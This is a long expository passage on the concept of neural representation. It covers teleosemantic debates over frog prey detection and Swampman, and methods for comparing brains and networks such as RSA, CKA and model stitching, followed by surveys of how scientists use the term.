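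Causal experiments can't show which of these contents is correct, because the theories don't differ about the causes. Small dark moving things trigger the state, the state triggers the frog's snap, and the snap often brings food. Silencing the relevant cells should stop the snapping, and stimulating them should start it, but both results would fit "food" as well as "something small, dark and moving". Baker and colleagues use the frog to show that we can have good evidence that a brain uses a state without knowing the state's content.

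The history of selection alone doesn't settle what a frog's state is about when it snaps at a fly. Fodor argued that if flies and small dark moving things always went together in the frog's habitat, snapping at one was exactly as useful as snapping at the other. Defenders of function reply that two properties can always occur together although only one of them causes a trait to spread. Hearts both pump and thump, for example, but they spread because they pump. This answers Fodor's general point well, but it doesn't decide the frog's case, because both properties played a causal part there. Frogs got fed by detecting small dark moving things, and the ability spread because those things were food.

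Choosing a user of the state does little to settle what the state is about, because the process that turns the frog towards its target could have the job of turning it towards food or towards something small, dark and moving. To conclude that the state is about food, Millikan has to rely on the conditions under which snapping helped frogs, since snapping at a small dark thing fed a frog only when that thing was food.

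But snapping at an infected fly didn't help either, nor did snapping while a hungry crow stood nearby. Critics say Millikan's theory therefore implies an absurdly specific content, such as "uninfected food with no crow around". Paul Pietroski makes a related objection with a story about the kimu, imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives some of them a state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy the sensation and climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from predators called snorfs, and the mutation spreads only for that reason.

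On Millikan's theory, the kimu's state means something like "fewer snorfs this way", not "red". Pietroski points out that kimu would walk into a crowd of snorfs to reach a red flag and might not recognise a snorf if they saw one. Millikan accepts this consequence of her theory and asks how else an animal could represent something as nutritious, since nutritional value is invisible.

Neander's theory gives the content "red", because an absence of snorfs never caused the state. It likewise gives the frog's state the content "small, dark and moving", because natural selection can't favour a sensitivity to nutrition that frogs' eyes have never had. A frog with a stomach full of lead pellets may therefore have made no perceptual error. Neander can say that the frog's perception was accurate but its behaviour failed, which is a reasonable description of an animal fooled by a decoy. However, her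 theory covers only simple perceptual states, so it doesn't explain how more sophisticated animals represent invisible properties.

Schulte's *How Frogs See the World* (2012) argues that intuitions about frogs are poor evidence and proposes checking whether the contents a theory assigns fit scientists' explanations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both Neander and Schulte think this test counts against Millikan, because mainstream theories of vision hold that the brain represents an object's visible features before any hidden ones. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* argues that none of the existing options solves the problem and offers a new version of teleosemantics based on explanation.

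The test also gives different results for different explanations. Explaining how signals from the eye pick out a target requires the content "small, dark and moving", while explaining why snapping keeps frogs alive requires mentioning food. That fits Egan's view that content is a gloss we add to make an explanation easier to follow. David Papineau and Daniel Dennett accept that a frog's state may have no single content. Having no single content is plausible for frogs, but people can think about food without thinking about small dark things, so a theory of human thought needs to separate the two.

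### Swampman

A thought experiment that Donald Davidson published in 1987 raises a different objection to theories based on history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" goes to Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy, and no one can tell the difference. But Swampman has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so if content requires a history of selection, nothing in his head is about anything.

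Many people find this unbelievable. In *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, Ryder informally surveyed colleagues who wanted a naturalistic theory of the mind, and found that Swampman was their main reason for rejecting teleosemantics. Consciousness makes it harder to accept that Swampman's states have no content. If his brain is just like Davidson's, he presumably has the same sensations, so a ripe tomato should seem red to him, and its seeming red seems to be a state with content. Dretske responded by denying that Swampman is conscious.

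Millikan had described a similar case in 1984 and accepted that such a creature would have no beliefs, hopes or fears. She defended this conclusion in *On Swampkinds* (1996). Her argument depends on what she calls real kinds, groups whose members resemble each other for a reason, so we can learn about some by studying others. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copies of the same genes and face similar pressures from natural selection.

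Davidson and Swampman belong to one real kind because they share an exact inner structure. We could infer from Swampman that Davidson speaks French with an accent. Davidson and the rest of us belong to another real kind, the human species, because of our shared history. But no real kind includes both Swampman and the rest of us, except very broad ones such as physical objects. If we know that humans salivate and that Swampman is a copy of a human, we can deduce that Swampman salivates. For Millikan, this deduction rests on logic, not on any process that makes humans and Swampman alike.

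She concludes that psychology doesn't apply to him, because it is the science of a historical species. On her view, his brain has no function, so nothing determines whether it is working properly. Thinking is no more its function than making good soup for a cannibal would be. His states can't be true or false, so he doesn't think.

Dretske made a similar point by imagining that a storm in a junkyard assembles a copy of his old car by chance. The needle of the copy's "fuel gauge" doesn't respond to the fuel in the tank. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it isn't malfunctioning, though we might call it broken.

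These replies weaken the objection without establishing that representation depends on history. Millikan shows that Swampman's resemblance to us doesn't automatically make him a member of our kind. But the two sides still disagree about whether representation is a historical kind, like a species, or a structural one, like gold.

Richmond agrees with Millikan that we can't just assume Swampman has representations. He uses the case to test how scientific explanations work. He imagines sending Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling either laboratory which one it has. Both teams record brain activity, build models and explain how their subject remembers things and finds his way around. Richmond sees no way in which the Swampman team would do worse. If its explanations work equally well and in the same way, they don't depend on a history of selection.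 So if the role of representation in science determines what representation is, we shouldn't define it by that history.

He compares this to the experiments with cardboard prey. Nobody objects that a cut-out isn't a real worm, because the experiment depends only on the toad responding to it in the same way as to prey. Similarly, Richmond's argument depends on the two teams explaining their subjects in the same way. He considers whether the team with Swampman might somehow be making up for the missing history, just as an animal with brain damage may succeed at a task by a new method. That is unlikely, since neither team knows whether any history is missing.

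Some defenders of function, including Shea, count learning and survival over short periods as sources of function, so Swampman would begin to acquire functions on his first morning. Richmond replies that Swampman could be studied in the laboratory before he acquires any. Richmond also asks why these theories include evolution at all if a morning's history is enough to establish functions.

A defender of history could reply that the explanations mention success and failure, which require a function. Richmond thinks scientists can study patterns of behaviour, or measure success without referring to selection. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure of how well a system keeps itself in existence is one candidate, since they designed it not to depend on the past.

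Suppose lightning produced a "swamp frog", a frog with no evolutionary history, and it snapped at a lead pellet. Researchers could discover every cause of the snap without appealing to evolutionary history, and could show that swallowing pellets shortens the frog's life. That would be enough to call the snap a failure, but they would still have to decide whether the frog had misrepresented the pellet as food or had correctly represented something small, dark and moving. An ordinary frog's history doesn't settle that question by itself either, so the swamp frog is no harder a case in this respect.

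## Comparing representations between systems

Researchers often want to know whether two systems represent the same things in the same way, for example to test whether an artificial network is a good model of a brain. They can't compare the systems neuron by neuron. A recording might cover 126 sites in a monkey's visual cortex while a layer of the network has 1,024 units, and there is no rule for pairing units with sites. Even two networks of identical design have this problem, because swapping two units in a layer along with all their connections doesn't change the output. The seventh unit in one network therefore need not correspond to the seventh unit in the other.

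The usual solution is to present the same stimuli to both systems and compare the overall arrangement of the responses. The table lists four methods and the aspects each one tests.

| Method | What it measures | Information | Usefulness | Usable format | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | whether the same pairs of stimuli produce similar responses in both systems | yes | only through the choice of stimuli | yes | no |
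| CKA and CCA | how far linear decoders for the two systems agree | yes | averaged over arbitrary tasks | yes | no |
| Linear prediction | how well weighted sums of one system's activity predict the other's | yes | only through the choice of stimuli | yes | no |
| Stitching | how well part of one network can replace part of another | yes | yes, for the chosen task | yes, for the second network's later layers | only in the combined network |

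### Representational similarity analysis

Suppose a researcher shows three pictures to a monkey and to a network, and records two neurons in the monkey and three units in the network.

| Picture | Two neurons (impulses per second) | Three units |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5, 5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Dog | 8, 9 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Car | 17, 10 | 3, 1, 2 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) has three steps:

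1. Within each system, measure the distance between the responses to each pair of pictures. For the cat and the dog in the monkey's brain, this is √((8 − 5)² + (9 − 5)²) = 5.
2. Collect the distances for each system in a table.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two tables.

| Pair | Distance in the brain | Distance in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 5 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 9.1 | 2.8 |
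| Cat and car | 13 | 3 |

The correlation here is 0.91. The researcher compares distances with distances, and so doesn't need to match each neuron with a unit. Three pairs are far too few for a real study, but 100 pictures give 4,950 pairs.

Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen explain that the distance between two responses determines how accurately a decoder can tell the stimuli apart, if the noise is normally distributed, independent and equally strong for every neuron and stimulus. Under the same assumptions, the full table of distances determines how well a linear decoder can read any feature of the stimuli. Real neurons don't meet these assumptions, but researchers can transform the data to meet them approximately.

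Two systems can also carry the same information with different distances. If the car is never confused with the animals despite noise, moving its response further from theirs changes the table without adding information. Rotating all the responses together leaves the table unchanged, but can make a signal inaccessible to later neurons that receive few inputs.

The choice of stimuli limits what a high correlation can show. A system with a single unit that responds only to size might have an activity of 1 for the cat, 2 for the dog and 4 for the car. Its distances would be 1, 2 and 3, which correlate with the brain's at over 0.999, better than the network's do. With these pictures, the researcher can't tell whether the brain separates animals from vehicles or small things from large ones. Adding pictures of a horse and a toy car would help distinguish these possibilities.

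### What the scores imply about decoders

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connect several related measures to decoding more precisely. One is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares tables of similarities instead of distances. They start with a task, which assigns a target value to each stimulus, and find the best linear decoder of that target for each system, with a penalty for large weights. If the two decoders give similar outputs across the stimuli, the systems agree on that task. Harvey and colleagues prove that linear CKA is the average agreement over many random tasks, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

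CKA = E⟨Xw, Yv⟩ / √( E⟨Xw, Xw⟩ · E⟨Yv, Yv⟩ )

X and Y are the two systems' responses after subtracting each neuron's average, and w and v are the best decoding weights for a task. The brackets denote the product of two sets of outputs, summed over stimuli, and E is the average over tasks. For the brain and network above, CKA is 0.94. If the penalty applies to the decoder's output instead of its weights, the same calculation gives a score based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method for finding weighted sums of each system's responses that rise and fall together.

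The proof assumes that the targets for different stimuli are uncorrelated and equally variable. A task that groups the cat with the dog is therefore no more typical than one that groups the dog with the car. Animals don't face tasks at random, so two systems could agree well on average but disagree about a distinction that matters to an animal. Harvey and colleagues also derive the best and worst agreement over all tasks, and suggest that researchers could instead choose a fixed set of tasks that suits the comparison.

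The Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after one system's responses are rotated and reflected to fit the other's as closely as possible. If the responses are suitably normalised, a small Procrustes distance guarantees that the decoders' outputs are close on average. The outputs can also be close on average when the Procrustes distance is large, if the differences between the systems are spread over many dimensions, so Procrustes is the stricter measure.

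None of these scores shows that either system uses the information, because researchers calculate them without measuring what the responses cause. Baker and colleagues therefore group RSA with linear decoding, as a way to find out whether two systems hold similar information in a similar, usable format.

### The same function with different internal states

Two systems that do the same thing can have dissimilar internal states. In the example, if we multiply the activity of the network's second unit by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the next layer receives exactly what it received before, so the output is the same for every picture. But the distances are now 10 for the cat and dog, 2.8 for the dog and car, and 10.4 for the cat and car, and the correlation with the brain falls from 0.91 to 0.04.

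Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom of this kind there is in a two-layer linear network, which computes

y = W₂W₁x

where x is the input and W₁x is the internal state. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because Q⁻¹ undoes Q. Braun and colleagues derived formulas for every solution with the lowest possible error on the training data. In one network that had learned where items belong in a hierarchy, they could choose weights so that the items' internal states formed the shape of an elephant when plotted. They did something similar with a nonlinear network that recognised handwritten digits. The internal states for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, and the network still gave every training image the same label as before.

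Internal states can also stay the same while the function changes, since a new W₂ gives a new output from the same W₁x.

These results apply to linear prediction as well as RSA. When Braun and colleagues predicted one network's internal states from another's, the score depended mainly on the type of solution each network had, and much less on whether the two computed the same function. Some solutions carry input information that the task doesn't need. The states of a network with this extra information can be used to predict those of a network without it, but not the reverse, because the second network lacks the information needed.

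The table of similarities in a trained network doesn't usually look like an elephant, so something must restrict the network's internal states. Of the three possible factors Braun and colleagues considered, only resistance to noise in the weights restricts them. Good performance on new data and resistance to noise in the input don't, because both depend only on the function the whole network computes. In the rescaled example, an error of 0.1 in one of the second unit's outgoing weights would shift the next layer's input by 1 when the picture shows the dog, compared with 0.1 before the change. Networks that tolerate such errors have to keep their weights and activities small, and for linear networks this leaves only one possible table of similarities, which the training data determine.

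The formulas apply only to linear networks with two layers. Braun and colleagues trained nonlinear networks to recognise digits, using eight random starting points, and then altered them without changing their output. Most of the altered networks were more sensitive to noise in the weights than the originals, as the theory would suggest.

### How easy features dominate a comparison

Ordinary training can also produce misleading comparisons. Lampinen and colleagues describe networks in which a feature that was easy to classify explained about ten times as much of the internal variation as a hard one, though the networks had learned both equally well. If each feature has two equally common values, the average states for the easy feature's two values are about three times as far apart as those for the hard feature's. A table of distances between states therefore mostly reflects the easy feature.

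Under RSA, a network trained on both tasks appeared very similar to networks trained only on the easy task and very different from those trained only on the hard one. The hard-task networks didn't appear particularly similar to each other either, although they all computed the same thing. In a further comparison, each network learned several easy tasks or several hard ones, with five networks for each combination. Networks trained on the hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs. The different ways of computing a hard feature don't produce matching distances.

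This is a problem for neuroscientists, who often measure how well one person's brain activity predicts another's and treat the result as the highest score a model could reasonably reach. If people's brains perform some difficult computations in different ways, a model could reach that score by matching only the simpler features that everyone shares. The easy-task networks couldn't perform the hard tasks, but by matching only the simpler features, they matched the hard-task networks better than the hard-task networks matched each other.

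Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases with other measures, such as the angle between responses. Ignoring signal strength would not help, because much of the variation inside a network is noise, which would then count as much as everything else. They also acknowledge that the high scores reflect a real similarity, since a network trained on both tasks does share a computation with one trained on the easy task. But a high score does not show that the two systems share all their important computations.

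### Stitching

Stitching compares networks by what they can do with each other's internal states. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced it in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it further. To stitch network A into network B, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Keep A's layers up to a chosen point and B's layers after the corresponding point.
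2. Connect them with a new layer, usually a linear one.
3. Train only the new layer, leaving everything else unchanged.
4. Subtract B's original error from the error of the combined network. The result is the stitching penalty.

If B misclassifies 5% of images and the combined network misclassifies 7%, the penalty is 2 percentage points. Bansal and colleagues found penalties of at most 3 points between image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Penalties were at most 5 points between networks trained with labels and networks trained without them, whereas CKA for such pairs ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. The penalty can be negative, as it was when early layers from a network trained on more data improved a network trained on less.

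A linear connection can undo the tenfold scaling in the earlier example, so the scaling doesn't distort the stitching result. If we appended 1,000 random numbers to a network's internal state, CKA would fall, but the new layer used in stitching could learn to ignore this irrelevant activity.

In stitching, B's later layers replace the researcher's decoder, so success shows that those layers can use A's information after a simple translation. It doesn't show that A itself uses the information, because A's later layers aren't part of the test.

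### Whether the connection does the work

The connecting layer could be flexible enough to make unrelated networks compatible. Bansal and colleagues tested this by replacing A with an untrained network and found a high penalty, especially at later layers. But *Model Stitching* (2023) reports high accuracy even when connecting a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another, although few people would expect those layers to share a representation. This suggests that the connecting layer may give B a state unlike any it normally receives that still leads to the right answer.

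Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks that could not have represented the same information. They trained one network to classify plain patches of colour and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. The digit network alone classified 99.0% of digits correctly. When they put the colour network in front of it and used colour patches as input, the combined network classified 100% of the patches correctly at every layer where they tried joining the two.

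Smith and colleagues then replaced the first network with random numbers grouped into clusters, one for each class. When they fed these into the later layers of a network trained on photographs, accuracy was again 100%, compared with 76.1% for the same network on photographs. When they fed them in at the two earliest points, accuracy was below 5%. Internal states from a photograph classifier also worked in the final layer of a birdsong classifier, with 88.4% accuracy on ten kinds of picture. In another test, they stitched a digit network to itself and trained the connection to give each digit the label of the next one. The connection learned to do this at the later layers, where a 7 was labelled as an 8, for example.

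They conclude that stitching mostly requires the first network to sort its inputs into well-separated clusters, which the connection can then match to the second network's clusters in any order. Accuracy fell when they made the random clusters overlap more. Their conclusion would also explain why an untrained network, which had not learned to separate the classes, failed the earlier check.

These tests are looser than normal stitching because the connection learned the first network's task instead of the second's. But Smith and colleagues also ran a more standard test, using digits on coloured backgrounds where the colour always matched the digit. When they stitched a network that relied on colour into one that relied on shape, the combination did better than the shape network alone. They note that Dujmović and colleagues had already used artificial images to make the same objection to RSA,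 that it can't distinguish networks that rely on different features.

A stricter test can detect such differences. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) started from random noise and searched for a substitute for each training image that produced almost the same internal state in the first network. They trained the connection on these substitutes, guided by the second network's own responses to them, and then tested it on ordinary images. If both networks rely on the same cues, the second network should respond to a substitute much as it does to the original, so the connection should still work. If they rely on different cues, the connection will learn the wrong translation from the substitutes.

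One network was trained on images in which the colour of an added pixel indicated the class. Standard stitching showed high similarity between this network and a normal one in the later layers, but in the stricter test the similarity quickly fell to chance. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights stayed more similar. Athanasiadis and colleagues also found that a standard connection could learn to use coloured pixels that neither network had encountered, so some of the success in ordinary stitching may be due to the connection alone. They admit that they have no independent measure of true similarity to check their test against.

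A failed stitch is ambiguous too, because the training may not have found a good connection. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connected two large vision models, DINOv2 (trained on images alone) and SigLIP2 (trained on images with text). They joined the models at the second of 24 layers. Training the connection directly on a satellite-image task gave 25.1% accuracy. Training it first to reproduce SigLIP2's final internal state, and then on the task, gave 51.7%. The models hadn't changed, so the poor first result was evidence about the training method, not the models' representations.

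Researchers can also train the connection to reproduce the second network's internal state at the point where the networks join. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) examines this approach. Matching internal states leaves less room for shortcuts, but it penalises differences that the later layers would ignore and can miss small differences that matter. Mai and colleagues found that a close match at an early layer could still lead to a large mismatch by the end of the network.

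### Whether AI models converge

Bansal and colleagues ask whether successful networks each have their own internal states, like snowflakes, or are all alike, like the happy families in the first line of *Anna Karenina*. They take their low penalties as support for the second possibility. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a broader version of this idea, the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which holds that models trained on different tasks and types of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

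The strongest recent evidence for compatibility comes from Mai and colleagues, because their models, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, differed in both data and training goals. To control for the flexibility of the trainable layer connecting the models, they also inserted the same layer into each model on its own. The combined models beat these controls at every layer tested, so the added layer alone can't explain the result. But combining the models should not have helped if they held identical information. Mai and colleagues conclude that the models have complementary strengths, which suggests that their representations are compatible but not identical.

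Smith and colleagues object to using stitching as evidence for the hypothesis. Random clusters can be stitched into a photograph classifier as well as a trained network can, even though they contain no model of reality. This undermines the inference from successful stitching to convergence, but doesn't show that the models have failed to converge. Huh and colleagues also relied mainly on the geometry of internal states and used stitching only as supporting evidence.

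The geometric evidence has a different weakness. High similarity between models might mean only that they all learn the same easy features, which then dominate the comparison. Lampinen and colleagues raise this possibility but don't consider it settled. A more favourable explanation for the similarity is that learning and efficient computation leave only a few good ways to represent the world.

Some convergence seems to depend on requirements beyond the task itself. In Braun and colleagues' theory, networks that compute the same function need similar internal states only if they also have to tolerate noise in their weights. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that networks trained to resist adversarial examples, images altered slightly to cause mistakes, were consistently more similar to each other in the stricter test than networks in any other pairing. If these results extend to larger models,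 training methods could make two models more alike without making either represent the world more accurately.

To show that models have converged in the information they use, a researcher would have to intervene on both. Suppose two networks stitch together perfectly, and the researcher removes the information about colour from each one's internal states. If only one network starts making mistakes, the two were relying on different information, even if their distances are also similar.

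## What different fields mean by representation

A machine learning engineer may call any layer of a network a representation of its input, while a neuroscientist who has silenced a brain area without effect may refuse to call the area's activity a representation. Baker and colleagues account for such differences by sorting the uses of the word into three levels. At Level 1, a representation is a state that carries information. At Level 2, it is a state that an agent could use, and at Level 3, one that the system actually uses. Each level suits different research, so a higher level isn't a better concept.

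### The three levels

Level 1 is the broad sense common in machine learning. It suits research on what makes one representation better than another, such as disentanglement. Neuroscientists also work at this level when they measure which stimuli make a neuron fire, although they often also suggest that later brain areas use the signal.

A state correlates with many things, and researchers at Level 1 can't determine which of them is its content. They also can't determine whether the state is ever wrong, as in the prism glasses example.

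Researchers at Level 2 look for what philosophers call a "how possibly" explanation, an account of how a system could do what it does. They typically claim that a certain area holds certain information in a certain format. For example, a linear decoder can tell from scans of the fusiform face area whether someone is looking at a face, but the face's identity is easier to decode from an area further forward in the temporal lobe. So the first area might detect faces and the second might identify them.

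An experimenter can test such a claim by building the specified decoder. If it fails, the information may be missing or in another format, and in a brain scan the signal may also be too brief or too localised to detect. Level 2 also suits engineers who adapt a trained network to a new task. They need the right information in a usable format, whether or not the original network used it.

The main weakness of Level 2 is that researchers have to assume at the start which task matters and which decoder resembles the brain. Level 2 gives them no way to settle disagreements about either assumption. They also can't tell whether the brain uses what the decoder reads.

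Level 3 research aims to explain how the system actually works. When a monkey judges the overall direction of a field of moving dots, its brain may also carry information about the directions of single dots and small clusters. All of this information could be useful, but perhaps only some of it affects the decision. A Level 3 researcher would use the word "representation" only for the states that affect it. The effect doesn't have to extend to behaviour. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex may hold something in memory that the animal turns out not to need, and we can still say that its memory system used their activity.

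Level 3 suits experiments that stimulate or silence brain areas or alter the internal states of language models. It also suits investigating a particular mistake. For example, if a robot's hand closes on empty air, an engineer will look for the internal state that made the robot act as if an object were there.

But showing that a state has an effect doesn't establish its content or format, as the frog's prey detectors illustrate. Level 3 also excludes states that matter only for later learning. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who memorises a foreign phrase by its sound, without knowing what it means. The memory has little influence on how they respond to the spoken language until they learn more of it. A Level 2 researcher can study what the memory contributes to that learning, because the memory is potentially useful from the start.

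### Whether the levels fit inside one another

Baker and colleagues define Level 2 in two slightly different ways. They first require a state to contain information related to the agent's goals and to have a format that makes the information actionable. They then restate the condition, requiring the information to be useful "and/or" in a usable format.

Their examples don't settle which version they intend. They count all the information about the dots' directions as Level 2 because it is potentially useful, without discussing its format. They also include a network trained only to categorise objects, because a linear decoder can read an object's pose from the network's middle layers. They point out that the pose is usable there but not useful on a narrow view of the network's task.

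The choice affects several of the cases discussed earlier. The table assumes that a linear decoder, or one of similar power, is the reader.

| Case | Level 1 | Level 2, if both are necessary | Level 2, if either is enough | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object identity in the retina's output | yes | no | yes | only after further processing |
| Wall texture in a later visual area of a rat solving a maze | yes | no | yes | no |
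| Tally of clicks in rat parietal cortex | yes | yes | yes | very little |
| Sounds from earlier trials in rat parietal cortex | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Imagined route through a corridor the rat has never visited | doubtful | yes, if a later process can read it | yes | unknown |
| Reward position in mouse place cells | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Defining a representation as information that is both useful and in a usable format makes more sense for explaining how a system could perform a task. A process can't act on information it can't read, and readable information about wall texture doesn't explain how a rat finds food. A looser definition that doesn't require both better describes what researchers do, since someone who compares the formats of two systems with representational similarity analysis (RSA) may have no particular goal in mind.

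Baker and colleagues also write that later levels are not necessarily nested within earlier ones. A Level 3 representation might not qualify at Level 2, and a Level 2 representation might not qualify at Level 1. The record of earlier sounds is an example of the first case, because it affects the rats' choices but doesn't help with the task. This holds only if Level 2 requires both usefulness and usable format. The imagined route may be an example of the second case, because it could help the rat plan even though it carries no information about the present state of the world.

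Baker and colleagues also take the levels to differ in the questions researchers ask. An experimenter can show that a frog uses a state to catch prey without studying the state's format. The experimenter may not know the format, but the state must still have a usable one, because some later process must be able to read it.

### The 2024 poll

At the 2024 Cognitive Computational Neuroscience meeting, Baker and colleagues explained the three levels to visitors to their poster and asked each to put a sticker on a grid. One axis was the level at which the visitor thinks about representations, and the other was the level at which they use the word in their published work. The sticker's colour indicated the visitor's field.

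The answers varied widely, but nobody reported using a higher level in their publications than in their own thinking. Some visitors, for example, think of representations as states that a system uses but publish claims only about states it could use. Baker and colleagues interpret this one-sided pattern as a sign that the levels are meaningful. A simpler explanation is that causal evidence is hard to get, so researchers often publish weaker claims than they believe.

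The poll can't show how common any of these views is, because the visitors had chosen to stop at a poster about representation and answered just after its presenters had taught them the classification. Baker and colleagues call the data informal and preliminary.

### A survey of scientists and philosophers

Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, writes that neuroscientists use the concept of representation broadly and without controversy, while philosophers of mind find it highly controversial. That doesn't mean neuroscientists agree on a definition. Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, asked researchers to define neural representation and received about as many definitions as replies, though all but one respondent accepted that it involves something neural and something in the environment.

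In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) asked people to apply the concept of representation to examples instead of defining it. In a transcript from The Transmitter (2025), Favela recalls being unhappy with philosophers who said that everyone knows what neuroscientists mean by "representation".

Participants read about studies that recorded the brain's response to pictures, mainly of faces. They then rated six descriptions on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Three descriptions were that the brain activity represents the picture, is about it or identifies it. Two were causal, namely that the activity responds to the picture or processes it. The last was that the activity carries information about the picture. Each participant saw four scenarios in random order.

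| Question | What the scenario described | Effect on willingness to say "represents" |
|---|---|---|
| Does scale matter? | a single neuron, or the whole fusiform face area | almost none |
| Does specificity matter? | an area that responds only to faces, or also to houses | psychologists agreed more when it responded only to faces; the difference for neuroscientists was not significant (p = 0.059) |
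| Does function matter? | a correlation alone, or an area that is part of a wider network | none found |
| Can the brain be wrong? | an area that responds to faces and, once, to a house | neuroscientists and psychologists tended to reject "misrepresents" |

Favela and Machery sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised on blogs, mailing lists and social media. Of the 736 people who completed the survey, the main analysis included 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Nearly nine in ten of the neuroscientists and psychologists were in the United States. Participants volunteered, so the sample may over-represent people already interested in the question.

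A large majority in each field answered yes when asked whether cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists were asked whether the activity in a particular example represents a picture, their average answer was close to "neither agree nor disagree". The answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two opposed camps. They agreed much more readily that the activity responds to the picture, processes it or carries information about it. Differences between the fields were small.

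Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is probably imprecise, and that scientists should either reform it or stop using it. They think the imprecision could cause pointless disputes. For example, some brain areas that control movement become active when people think about the meanings of words. Researchers disagree about whether this activity is part of the concepts themselves or a side effect. Favela and Machery doubt that researchers can settle this without a clearer idea of what a representation is.

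A neutral answer may come from thinking at Level 3 rather than from confusion. Someone who thinks at that level should withhold judgement until an experimenter has intervened, and none of the scenarios described an intervention. The third scenario is some evidence against this explanation, because learning that the area belongs to a wider network should have made such a person more willing to say "represents". The result on error could also have another explanation, since a single response to a house could be noise.

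Richmond raises a more basic objection in a commentary on *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023). He accepts that scientists have no clear way to tell which brain activity counts as a representation, but argues that the concept can be useful without one. Researchers sometimes model misinformation as a virus, or traffic as a fluid. A survey asking them whether traffic is a fluid wouldn't show what the concept contributes to their work. Richmond suggests testing what people can do with a description, such as which predictions they make after describing a system in terms of its function.

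The suggestion is good, but the comparison has a weakness. An engineer who models traffic as a fluid knows that cars aren't a liquid, while many neuroscientists who say that MT represents motion seem to mean it literally.

Favela and Machery have since become more tolerant of vagueness. According to the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 213 Representations in Minds and Brains*, they suggested in a follow-up article that it may be fine for people to use "representation" in slightly different ways, and that this may even help disciplines communicate.

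### Other divisions

The three levels are one of several ways to divide the concept. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, proposed four criteria that neural activity should meet to count as a representation:

- It correlates with the thing it represents.
- It has a causal effect on behaviour.
- It has this causal role exclusively, so the behaviour fails without it.
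- It has a purpose that determines when it is a misrepresentation.

The third criterion is very demanding, because it would exclude any area whose loss another area can compensate for. The published version, *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (2022), has only three aspects: correlation, causal role and purpose.

The first two of these correspond to information and actual use. Purpose overlaps with usefulness, but it also has to explain error. For example, many animals flee from a dark shape that grows rapidly in their visual field. The neural activity may correlate perfectly with the growing shape, but fleeing makes sense only if the shape is dangerous. Correlation alone would favour "growing dark shape" as the content, while purpose favours "danger". This division doesn't treat format separately, so it is less helpful for describing what changes between the retina and the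 temporal cortex.

Rosa Cao, who co-wrote *Use and usability*, connects the concept of representation to what an explanation needs. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, quote Cao's view that neural representations should link facts about the brain's wiring to the interpretations that define what we want to explain. According to Richmond, in *What is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Cao holds that whether a state is a representation depends on the explanatory context and on how scientists use the state. But Cao also sets two conditions that neural activity correlated with a variable must meet to count as a representation of it, so scientists can't call whatever they like a representation.

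According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary, Poth and Schuster argue that the concept of representation in modern AI is fundamentally different from the concepts used in cognitive science and for scientific models. The differences concern semantic content, the ability to misrepresent, and use. People often assume, on this account, that representations in modern AI are of the same kind as the others.

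This fits engineers who call every layer a representation of the input, but it fits researchers who intervene on language models less well. Harding's criteria for representation in these models explicitly include both use and misrepresentation. AI researchers therefore seem to use more than one concept, depending on the project. *What are we talking about?* describes a similar range across the brain and cognitive sciences, from a simple correlation between a neural response and a stimulus to a model of the world that works even when the stimulus is absent.

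### Whether one definition is necessary

Krakauer and Ramsey's objection about causal mediators applies Ramsey's more general demand to brain experiments. Ramsey argues that researchers who call a state a representation should be able to say what job it does as a representation, and that if a simpler description explains the state's role just as well, calling it a representation adds nothing to the explanation.

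*Predictive processing and the representation wars* applies the same demand to the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input and passes on the errors. It argues that the predictions and the errors both concern only conditions close at hand, so we can explain what these signals do without calling them representations. Appealing to biological function would not help, because theories based on function tell us what a representation is about only once we have decided that a state is a representation. Structural representations, such as maps, have a better chance of meeting Ramsey's demand. Artiga explains that the concept is meant to pick out processes that we can't easily explain in any other way.

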